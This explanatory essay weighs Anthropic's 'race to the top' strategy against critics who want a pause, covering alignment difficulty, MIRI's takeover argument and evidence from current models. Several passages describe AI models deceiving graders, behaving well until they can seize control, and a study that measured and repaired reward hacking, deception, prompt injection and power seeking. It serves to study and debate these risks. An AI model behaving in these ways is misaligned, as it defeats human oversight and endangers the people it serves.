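# The disagreements that decide whether Anthropic makes AI safer: Anthropic and the advocates of a pause

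## Two verdicts on Anthropic and how to find the cruxes

Anthropic is an American company that develops large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Former employees of OpenAI founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It is also a frontier company, meaning that its models are among the most capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could do catastrophic harm. People could use it to attack computer networks or build biological weapons. Developers could also fail at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. He also believes that having a careful company among the leaders makes such a catastrophe less likely.

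Many people who share his alarm believe that Anthropic makes it more likely. Both views appeared in one week of September 2026. An Anthropic researcher resigned because he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. That Saturday, Amodei called for slower progress but not a halt, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

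You can't tell which side someone takes from how worried they are about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. But in a July 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave roughly even odds that things go well and defended Anthropic's course. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a sellout for it in a conversation with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. The verdict on Anthropic must therefore also depend on beliefs about how hard alignment is, how rival companies behave, and what governments can do.

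### Anthropic's argument

The fullest statement of the company's reasoning comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that he published on 30 November. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it, because a sizable number of organisations can. Some of them answer to authoritarian states, which must not get there first.
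2. The size of the risk is not fixed. It depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices the risk can be very small.
3. A company that builds carefully and still succeeds commercially changes how the others build. Amodei's name for this is the race to the top.
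4. The pull on the others is stronger when the careful company is in the lead.
5. Being in the lead also speeds up the whole field, but the gain from the pull is larger than the harm from the speed.
6. So the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

Amodei mostly assumes the first premise. He supports the third by arguing that other companies adopt published safety techniques, and that they take up a practice once recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it. He says the fifth involves a real tension, and he defends the premise by pointing to the company's record.

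The second premise matters more than it seems to, because the value of pulling rivals up to Anthropic's standard depends largely on whether that standard makes AI safe. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point against Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since nothing else would justify the strategy.

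Amodei denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind, and he adds that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, from behind the leader. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar defence of careful frontier companies, but his depends on their being first. His "Plan C" is a fallback in case the world cannot agree on a pause. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes really dangerous, use the lead to work on safety, and release an aligned system just before the others catch up. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replies that such a plan looks sensible only to the group that trusts itself, and that the world goes badly if everyone reasons this way. Even if he is right, his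 reply mostly does not apply to Amodei's six steps.

Two of Anthropic's policies follow from the chain. One is pacing, or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training. A pause is a temporary stop to training or research on more capable models, by one company or several. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a gold mine for such research and thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

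The other policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published rules on the safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable. In February 2026 the company dropped the RSP's commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz, who regards the change as a broken promise, reports Anthropic's reason in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: with competitors pressing on, keeping the commitment would not make the world safer. This reasoning relies on the first premise.

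### What the critics believe

The critics are a looser party than one company, and no one person need accept every line of what follows. As a composite, their argument runs:

1. Nobody yet knows how to align an AI system far more capable than people, and finding out will take many years. Any company's lead over its rivals is much shorter.
2. If someone builds such a system before then, catastrophe is likely whoever builds it.
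3. One more strong competitor brings that day closer.
4. The good practices that rivals copy from Anthropic fall far short of what the problem needs.
5. Companies and governments could agree to stop or slow down, and they are likelier to do so if people inside the industry refuse to go on and say why in public.
6. So Anthropic's part in the race raises the total risk.

The two chains contradict each other at some points but not at others. Amodei's second premise more or less directly contradicts the critics' first two. His third premise and the critics' fourth can both be true, because rivals may copy Anthropic faithfully and what they copy may still be inadequate. Mowshowitz holds roughly that position. He likes the recruiting mechanism but calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". He also objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability)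 while it races to the top, so others follow it in both.

Some critics argue more simply that one should not help build something that might kill everyone. This argument needs no estimate of what rivals would do. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, calls it the obvious first-level response and says that anyone who departs from it needs a very good reason.

### What each group asks for

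The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, makes the most far-reaching demand, an international halt in which governments agree to stop work towards superintelligence and enforce the agreement. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Mowshowitz sketches Yudkowsky's view, alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try, and handing the research to AI systems would miss something essential. If that is right, every developer has to stop, including the careful ones, and Anthropic's merits hardly matter.

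PauseAI US campaigns for an international treaty that pauses frontier development until it is safe to proceed. StopTheRace, which marched between the San Francisco offices of AI companies in March 2026, has a smaller demand. According to the writer Robin Sloan, who joined the march, it wants the head of every major laboratory to publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. Anthropic would not have to pause while the others continued, so a person could accept all six of Amodei's steps and still support this demand.

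Anthropic has not signed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had agreed informally to something like the demand, while Anthropic had expressed interest but made no explicit commitment in its new RSP. The campaign's page, which SFist (2026) quotes, cites Amodei's remark at Davos in January 2026 that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. Michael Trazzi, the campaign's organiser, answers that saying what you expect to do is not committing to it. SFist raises the practical difficulty that the Chinese companies would also have to agree.

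Anthropic's public position on pausing is hard to pin down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, on 4 June. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. The best consistent reading is probably that Anthropic wants a pause mechanism to exist but thinks it would be wrong to use it yet. That leaves open when using it would be right.

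The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause before negotiations. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) asks for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants a determined attempt at an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Like Amodei, Lifland refuses to let China win, and they disagree largely over which step comes first and how much time alignment needs.

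Some critics on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, object to joining the race at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, told Alexander in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces that he found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of six to twelve months to produce a solution to alignment. Alexander had put the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent and given a really good version of Plan C a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Habryka opposes joining the race, but he would risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Another critic on the forum, Mikhail Samin, says that Anthropic's part in the race makes everyone die sooner and with higher probability, though he has no strong view on people who do alignment work there.

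Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, makes the objection by asking the reader to imagine governing Mexico and learning that drug cartels are arming to overthrow the state. A second group of citizens is also arming, and plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether, after breaking up the cartels' plot, you would reward the second group or arrest it too.

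Alexander coined the label SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the demand that companies and employees stop regardless of what others do. Some people hold this position, but few hold it in its pure form, as Mowshowitz, who defends much of it, acknowledges. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments.

### What a crux is and how to test for one

The word "crux" comes from the same community. Bensinger, Raemon and gjm call belief B a crux for belief A if changing your mind about B would change your mind a lot about A. Suppose you say that you cycle to work because the bus is expensive. The price is a crux if you would take the bus once it became free. If you would still cycle, the real reason is something else, perhaps that you like the exercise.

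The test is the same for larger questions. A person states the verdict, picks one belief behind it, imagines in some detail learning that the belief is false, and sees whether the verdict changes. In an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo notes that the objection a critic raises is often not the "true rejection", because the critic would still reject the view even if somebody fully answered the objection. Cruxes also come in degrees, since giving up a belief may shift a verdict without reversing it. In *Double Crux*, a handbook chapter from the Center for Applied Rationality, Sabien teaches a version for two people, who look for one belief that would change one person's verdict if it were true and the other's if it were false.

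Amodei names one of his cruxes. He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not be first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he makes no such promise about the other two reasons.

How long alignment will take looks like a crux for Lifland. He argues that international coordination is likely necessary because alignment needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. If he were persuaded that a year or two would be enough, he would lose most of that argument. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so they may share a double crux. But Lifland's standard is higher than greatly reducing the risk, since he wants us to know with high confidence how to build such systems safely. Part of their disagreement may therefore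 be about how much risk is tolerable, which alignment research would not settle.

In Pace's story, the second militia has the better intentions, and he still expects the reader to arrest it. So the claim that Anthropic is more conscientious than its rivals, which matters a great deal to Alexander, is not a crux for Pace.

### Three questions that people run together

"Is Anthropic good?" combines at least three questions, each comparing a different pair of scenarios. Whether it was good to found the company depends on how the years since 2021 compare with the same years without Anthropic. Whether its presence is good now depends on how a future with Anthropic at the frontier compares with one without it. Whether it should stop today depends on how continuing compares with stopping, given that rivals have already caught up or nearly so.

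People can judge Anthropic's founding one way and whether it should continue another. Someone may think the founding was a mistake because it added a competitor, and still want the company to continue because closing it would not recover the lost time. Someone else may approve of the founding but want Anthropic to stop now, because a stop by a leading company would matter more than a stop by a minor one. A company could also stop in several ways. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one laboratory stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows.

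A belief can therefore be a crux for one question and idle for another:

| Belief | Was founding it good? | Is its presence good now? | Should it stop today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early years sped up the whole field | Crux | Not a crux; the speed-up has already happened | Not a crux, for the same reason |
| Rivals copy its safety practices | Crux | Crux, if they still do | Depends on whether they would copy a stop as well |
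| Its staff and customers would go to less careful rivals if it closed | Not a crux; it concerns the present | Crux | Crux, except for those who object to taking part at all |
| Nobody can make superintelligence safe in the time available | Matters if the company also shortened that time | Matters if it is still shortening it | Crux for Amodei, by his own account |

A company can be safer than its rivals and still raise total risk, and overlooking this is the most common error in the debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whichever wins. A fourth company joins that is equally likely to win but more careful, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. If nothing else changes, total risk falls to 27.5 per cent. But if the extra competitor makes everybody hurry,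 adding five points to every company's figure, total risk rises to 32.5 per cent, even though the newcomer is still ten points safer than each rival. In this example, the newcomer lowers total risk only if the added hurry raises each figure by less than 2.5 points. In a race to the top, where the newcomer's example brings the other three down to 25 per cent and nobody hurries, total risk falls to 23.75 per cent.

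Amodei's conclusion avoids the error by comparing the world with Anthropic to the world without it. Alexander's defence is more vulnerable to it. In a reply to Buterin that Pace quotes, he compares supporting the better companies to voting for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. But an election produces a winner however many people vote, and an extra vote for the lesser evil doesn't make the election more dangerous. Pace chose the militia analogy because an extra militia does make a country more dangerous. Whether the AI race is more like the election or the militias depends on how much danger an additional careful competitor adds, which can't be determined from either analogy.

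The opposite mistake is to conclude that Anthropic does harm because it is not good enough. A company can lower the risk somewhat and still leave it intolerably high. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic can be the best of the alternatives and still be insufficient. He thinks the company looks great to anyone who believes that the problems are hard but that its methods can solve them. If the problems are much too hard for those methods, he expects things to go very badly for everyone.

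## Estimating how hard alignment is and how long it needs

Amodei and the critics disagree about how hard alignment is. He assumes that the right choices can make the risk very small, while they claim that nobody will learn to align a superintelligence in the time available. Nobody has built an AI system far more capable than people, so neither side has measured how hard it would be to align one. Anthropic extrapolates from experiments on its existing models, and MIRI argues from how stronger systems would differ from those models.

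### Anthropic's account

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It compared the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People who check the work of a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position.

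Anthropic did not say how hard the problem is. It thought that anything from very easy to impossible was plausible, gave no probabilities, and described three cases:

| Case | What would be true | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The techniques of 2023 are already largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social upheaval | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with the upheaval |
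| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused work prevents it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail, and sound the alarm |

The main techniques in the optimistic case are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. At the easy end of the intermediate case, developers make steady progress by refining such techniques. At the hard end, their best hope is mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the computations inside a network do. Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" case,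 in which the world might halt AI progress while it focuses on safety research, so the company's own strategy allowed for a halt in some circumstances.

To find out which case is real, Anthropic proposed to experiment on the most capable models. It argued that the most serious problems may appear only near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question too hard to settle alone. Anthropic also argued that developers need to see how a method behaves as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it expected that only work on large models would produce compelling evidence of the danger.

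This is a good argument that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but a weaker argument that they need to work for a company that competes at the frontier, because companies could give outsiders access, as Amodei now proposes to do with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's partial answer was that somebody also has to build an organisation that can quickly put the latest safety research into real systems.

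The argument assumes without proof that experiments on today's models can tell the cases apart. Anthropic conceded that the most pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If it does, good behaviour in today's models can raise your estimate of the pessimistic case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think the three cases equally likely. You give today's models a 90 per cent chance of behaving well in the optimistic case, 50 per cent in the intermediate case, and 90 per cent in the pessimistic case, where the trouble starts later. If the models do behave well, your estimate of the intermediate case should fall to 22 per cent, and your estimates of the other two should rise to 39 per cent each. Good behaviour should reassure you about the pessimistic case only if you think that case would have shown some trouble by now.

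Anthropic's rule was to assume that the world may be in a pessimistic case until there is sufficient evidence that it is not. That rule is hard to reconcile with training the next, more capable model. Scaling up quickly does little harm if alignment is easy, but if alignment is nearly impossible, scaling is itself the danger, and Anthropic's accompanying safety research cannot make up for it.

Amodei sounds more confident in 2026 than Anthropic did in 2023. He expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and says that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but Anthropic left open in 2023 whether this would hold for far more capable ones. *Anthropic co-founder’s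 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei would use the extra time from pacing for operational excellence, alignment with human values, interpretability and more testing, which are sensible plans for the intermediate case.

### MIRI's account

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to its case, starts from the companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can do, which recent progress seems to have brought within reach. The argument from there to disaster is older. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, gave 43 reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more, is likely to be lethal. His later book with Soares makes the same case for general readers. The core of it runs:

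1. AI will not stop at human ability, and a system far more capable than people could overpower them.
2. Training rewards behaviour. It does not give developers precise control over the goals that produce the behaviour.
3. A powerful system will meet situations unlike those in its training, where the same goals may lead it to behave quite differently.
4. So methods that worked on weak systems can fail on strong ones.
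5. The first time developers run a system that could overpower them, they cannot recover from a failure and try again.
6. Alignment therefore has to work on the first critical try, using methods that nobody has tested under the conditions that matter.

The least obvious claim is that rewarding a behaviour may not give a model the value behind it. If a company rewards honest answers, a model that values honesty will earn the reward, but so will one that has learned to say whatever its graders cannot fault. As long as the graders catch every lie, the two models behave alike, so training cannot favour one over the other. They behave differently only when nobody can check the answer, which is when people would most want to rely on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky often gives the example of evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

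This shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good goals, but not that bad goals are likely. To show that, MIRI has to argue that training is much more likely to produce goals that will fail than goals that will hold up, and nobody knows how to measure this. The example of evolution gives the claim some support, but developers, unlike evolution, can to some extent inspect what they produce and change their method when it goes wrong.

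Raymond Arnold, in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, shares much of MIRI's view and argues that alignment is very hard. An AI system's goal has to stay the same while its picture of the world changes. If its makers want it to protect people, "people" has to keep meaning what they meant, even after the system has learned far more than they know about what people are. The goal also has to be right in almost mathematical detail, because a system that optimises to an extreme will find any gap. Arnold doesn't think a system that only answers questions avoids the problem, since it would need something like goals to solve hard scientific problems. An early reader at Anthropic disagreed, and saw no serious barrier to systems that do research faster than people by splitting it into local tasks, each with an overriding instruction to stop if the task is unsafe.

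The claim about the first critical try is nearly true by definition, since a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to try again. The open question is how much developers can learn from earlier tries. If capability rises in small steps, they will have studied many systems slightly weaker than the first one that could overpower them, and the lessons may carry over. MIRI answers that small steps don't remove the difference, because a system that would like to seize control but can't has a reason to behave well, and it loses that reason once it can succeed. How much this matters depends on whether developers can recognise such a system beforehand, by looking inside it or by testing it in staged situations.

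Yudkowsky says that people are not on course to solve alignment in time, though he leaves open that they could with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares the problem to neural networks, whose builders used a poor kind of artificial neuron for decades before a simpler and better one caught on. Alignment may also have simple solutions that nobody will find soon enough. His view is closer to what Anthropic calls the near-pessimistic case than to its pessimistic one, and Anthropic itself named a halt as a possible response to the near-pessimistic case. Anthropic and MIRI disagree more about which case is real than about what to do in each.

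### Letting AI do the research

MIRI's argument concerns extremely powerful systems, and the best reply to it is that people may never have to align one unaided. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, made this case to Arnold. He agrees that current methods won't scale to unlimited optimisation, but says developers may need only a moderately powerful system that can help with a "pivotal act", something that stops anyone from building reckless AI. After that they could take their time. Thomas asks whether an AI with an IQ of 150 could help align one of 155 in a way that people can follow, and whether that one could help with the next. If this process fails at some point, he wants to know where, and whether it fails before the AI is strong enough for the pivotal act. Arnold calls this fairly reasonable and says he has not seen a thorough answer from the pessimists.

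His own answer is that a system strong enough to help would already be dangerous. The only plausible technology he could think of was one that makes people much smarter, through biology or by copying minds into computers. He thinks an AI able to invent such technology quickly would need the same stable, abstract goals that make superintelligence hard to align, and that slightly different training might turn it against its makers. Someone would also have to indefinitely prevent clever people from building AI recklessly.

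Arnold thinks that getting safely from near-human to vastly superhuman AI takes "technical philosophy". He means the ability to reason with extreme precision about abstract concepts, some of which people have argued over for thousands of years. A commenter under his post replied that people need to build only one system that they can trust with long, open-ended work they cannot check. That system could then supply the philosophy needed to align its successors. To build it, developers would find examples of misalignment and try countermeasures on them, and the commenter guessed that 32 tries would probably be enough. This assumes that developers can tell whether a countermeasure removed the misalignment or only replaced it with a kind they can't detect. The commenter agreed that detection is probably the central difficulty. Arnold replied that judging such results already takes philosophical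 skill.

Critics of the AI companies see the hope that AI will help solve alignment as the weakest part of the companies' plans. In *The Curve Bends You* (October 2026), Mowshowitz describes the plan as solving today's practical problems and then having current AI figure out the rest. He objects that alignment touches every aspect of the world and is among the hardest things for an AI to get right, even if it means well, and that mistakes grow as each generation of AI shapes the next. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a reply from MIRI's side to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares the problem to a thirty-digit combination lock and argues that solving it would mean inventing several new fields of science within a few years.

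If alignment is like a combination lock, which stays shut unless every digit is right, many AI researchers may produce many plausible failures. If it is more like engineering, where a partly correct design partly works and its faults can be found, their work could help a great deal. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether solutions can be checked. A computer can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a system will stay safe once it is far more capable than its makers.

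Letting AI do research is different from letting it take control, although critics suspect that the first will lead to the second. In Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, rejects planning to let AI take control. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that monitoring by AI systems will keep people in control and that aligned systems will stay ahead of misaligned ones, but he thinks this will fail on the current path. According to Mowshowitz, success would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set.

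### From difficulty to years

Amodei's old objection to slowing down was that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes a harsher version of it, attacking people who assume that slower progress means more care but can't explain why it should. It makes one exception, for Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. The objection is fair against anyone who names a number of years without saying what work would fill them. It doesn't apply to Amodei, who has a list of such work, or to Arnold, who argues that some of the work is slow by nature.

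Arnold takes from Soares the argument that hiring more people does not speed up all research. Some research gets easier with better models to study or more people to study them, but some needs one person to think deeply for a long time and bring many concepts together, which has historically taken decades. Arnold therefore takes seriously a pause of 10 to 30 years, while he reads Anthropic as preparing people for a slowdown of 6 to 12 months.

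AI labour might shorten the time alignment needs. Alexander asks how much of the alignment problem would remain after 10,000 copies of GPT-6 had worked on it for a subjective century. That is a million researcher-years, and if each copy could think productively for a century, it would also answer the point about serial research. Alexander assumes there will be time to use this labour, because he expects about a year in which AI advances by a full model generation every few months before such advances start to take days. Arnold accepts some of this, and in his exchange with the commenter he suggests that closely watched AI systems could turn a pause of 10 to 30 years into one of 3 to 10. He does not think this rescues Anthropic's strategy, because governments are about as unprepared for the shorter pause as for the longer one.

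Lifland gives no range for his "many years", though he has already allowed for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. His group has also estimated how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. One proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The group's median estimate is that this rule, if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, but at its starting length the estimated delay is well short of the year or two he hopes for.

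The figures people quote also refer to different things:

| Who | How long | What the time would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | An extra year or two before models reach critical capability | A greatly reduced risk |
| The commenter on Arnold's post | One year's worth of delay, devoted to safety | A fall in risk from about 40 to about 20 per cent |
| Lifland | Many years of slowdown | A very small risk, and high confidence in the method |
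| Arnold | Possibly 10 to 30 years, or 3 to 10 with AI's help | A safe passage to vastly superhuman AI |

Someone could accept every row, because a year may halve the risk and still leave it far too high. The commenter's year could also mean devoting half of a company's computing power and researchers to safety for two years, around the time AI automates AI research, rather than stopping completely.

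### Whether a 15 per cent chance is decisive

Arnold thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that alignment is really hard. He can see how a reasonable person might put the chance that it needs a pause of 10 to 30 years as low as 15 per cent, but he thinks that even at 15 per cent it would be crazy to race as Anthropic does. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that 15 per cent would be a crux but put his own figure at about 5 per cent, and later at 2 to 5 per cent. He added that he might go much higher on the weaker claim that alignment will take at least some years of serial research with models stronger than today's.

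The commenter's estimate was also about 5 per cent, but they said that raising it to 15 or even 50 per cent would hardly change their strategy. They guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk from around 40 to around 20 per cent. They thought such a pause was much easier to get than one of 20 years, and they saw nothing Anthropic could do to make the longer pause likely enough to be worth aiming for.

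A simple calculation shows when the commenter is right. Suppose a company must either prepare a one-year pause or campaign for a pause of decades, and a failed campaign would leave it with no pause. The long pause would remove the risk of catastrophe. If alignment needs decades, catastrophe is certain without the long pause. If it doesn't, the risk is 40 per cent with no pause and 20 per cent with the short one. With a 5 per cent chance that alignment needs decades, campaigning is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 44 per cent. With a 15 per cent chance the threshold is 35 per cent, and with a 50 per cent chance it is 14 per cent.

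So the choice between 5 and 15 per cent matters only to someone who puts the campaign's chance of success between 35 and 44 per cent. For most people, how likely a long pause is will matter more than the difference between Arnold's figure and Hatfield-Dodds's. The calculation also applies only if a company must choose between preparing for a short pause and calling for a long one. A company that can do both probably should, as Lifland does when he asks for an immediate pause and then negotiations.

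Arnold conceded that his argument, as stated, was not very persuasive, but added that Anthropic's conduct actively damages the chances of a long pause. The commenter replied that Anthropic does only a small part of that damage and could still change course later. They suspected that the real disagreement is over the size of the risks, guessing that the Anthropic leaders who think about these questions put the risk of misalignment at about a fifth of the commenter's own estimate and the risk from totalitarian regimes at about twice the commenter's. If so, Arnold's argument about the hardest cases is aimed at people who doubt that misalignment is the main problem.

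### A 90 per cent chance on a short lead

Alexander and Habryka are the furthest apart of those who have published estimates. Alexander gives a really good Plan C a 90 per cent chance of success, while Habryka doesn't believe that a lead of 6 to 12 months could be enough. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander explains that he started from his overall 25 per cent chance of doom. He argued that a really good version of the plan would lead to a much better world than the one he expects, so the risk there should be a little less than half as large.

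That is a sensible way to keep two estimates consistent, but it leaves out what researchers would do during those months. Anyone who doubts the 25 per cent figure will also doubt the 90 per cent. Besides his objection about time, Habryka thinks it is wrong for one group to build such a system unilaterally and bet everything on getting it right.

Alexander's optimism comes partly from a theory that today's models inherit something like human virtue because they learn by imitating people. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He says the theory implies that a model is virtuous as soon as it has learned to predict human text, and that developers corrupt it only afterwards, by training it on tasks with checkable answers, which he calls highly misleading at best. He does share Alexander's picture of how the plan could succeed, in which developers rely on a series of practical fixes for long enough to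 get AI working on alignment, and alignment might then reinforce itself.

### How estimates go wrong

People often quote a probability of doom without saying which plan it assumes. Two people who agree about alignment can give different probabilities because they disagree about which plan is politically likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that both put the risk at 5 per cent with an international halt, 12 per cent with a careful company-led plan and 40 per cent with a hurried race. If one of them gives these plans chances of 10, 40 and 50 per cent, that person's overall probability of doom is about 25 per cent. If the other gives them chances of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the result is about 16 per cent.

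Two people can also give the same total risk and draw opposite conclusions about a halt. One may think the risk is 25 per cent whatever anybody does, and so see no point in a halt. The other may think it is 5 per cent with a halt and 40 per cent without one, and so believe a halt matters more than anything else.

An estimate of the probability of doom may also include dangers unrelated to the difficulty of alignment. Mowshowitz lists several ways someone could reach a probability above 90 per cent. They might, for example, share Yudkowsky's view that alignment must succeed on the first try, or think that the practical methods could work but that companies will carry them out badly. They might also expect alignment to succeed and people to then use the aligned systems in a way that dooms them anyway. More alignment research would do little about that last danger, and someone who fears it might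 even think alignment is easy.

Estimates can also differ because they cover different systems and periods. The Indian Express reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its own models going off the rails from "very low" to "low". This does not necessarily contradict the researcher who resigned in September over the danger of extinction, because he was forecasting ten years of models from every developer, while the company was assessing only the models it had.

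## Reading the evidence from today's models

Anthropic and OpenAI published a lot in 2026 about how their own models go wrong, and people on both sides cite it. Most of it does little to show which side is right. Anthropic expects careful training to produce models that behave well most of the time, with faults that developers can find and fix. MIRI expects much the same of today's models, because its warning is about systems strong enough to overpower people. A finding helps settle the dispute only if one side's account made it more likely than the other's did.

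### How far a finding should move an estimate

Suppose somebody thinks the two accounts equally likely. If a new model passes a standard safety test that it had a 90 per cent chance of passing on either account, this person should still think them equally likely. Ten more results of the same kind would not change that.

Suppose researchers check a model for a fault that had a 60 per cent chance of turning up if MIRI is right and a 20 per cent chance if Anthropic is right. Someone who thinks each side is equally likely to be right can picture 100 worlds, with MIRI right in 50 and Anthropic right in the other 50. The fault turns up in 30 of MIRI's worlds and 10 of Anthropic's, so MIRI is right in 30 of the 40 worlds where researchers find it. If they do find it, that person's estimate that MIRI is right should rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Somebody who began at 10 per cent should move to 25,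 and somebody who began at 90 should move to 96. All three have updated correctly on the same evidence, and they still disagree.

If the researchers look for the fault and don't find it, the estimate for MIRI's account should fall from 50 to 33 per cent. If good behaviour is equally likely on both accounts, so is bad behaviour, and neither is evidence for either account. Pessimists sometimes say that good behaviour proves nothing, because a scheming model would behave well too, but by that reasoning failures prove nothing either. A pessimist can consistently give a failure much weight and its absence little only if the failure was improbable on both accounts. For example, if the chance of finding the fault is 3 per cent on MIRI's account and 1 per cent on the other, finding it still raises the estimate from 50 to 75 per cent, while not finding it lowers the estimate only to 49.5.

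### Repairing failures that researchers can measure

Some of the best news for Anthropic's account came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten known alignment failures. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or training on the benchmarks. The scoring program rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

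The agents improved the scores on all ten failures, though by very different amounts. The table shows what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

| Failure | What the model did wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Gamed a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, stated something that it knew to be false | 82% |
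| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in the material it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or acted on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
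| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

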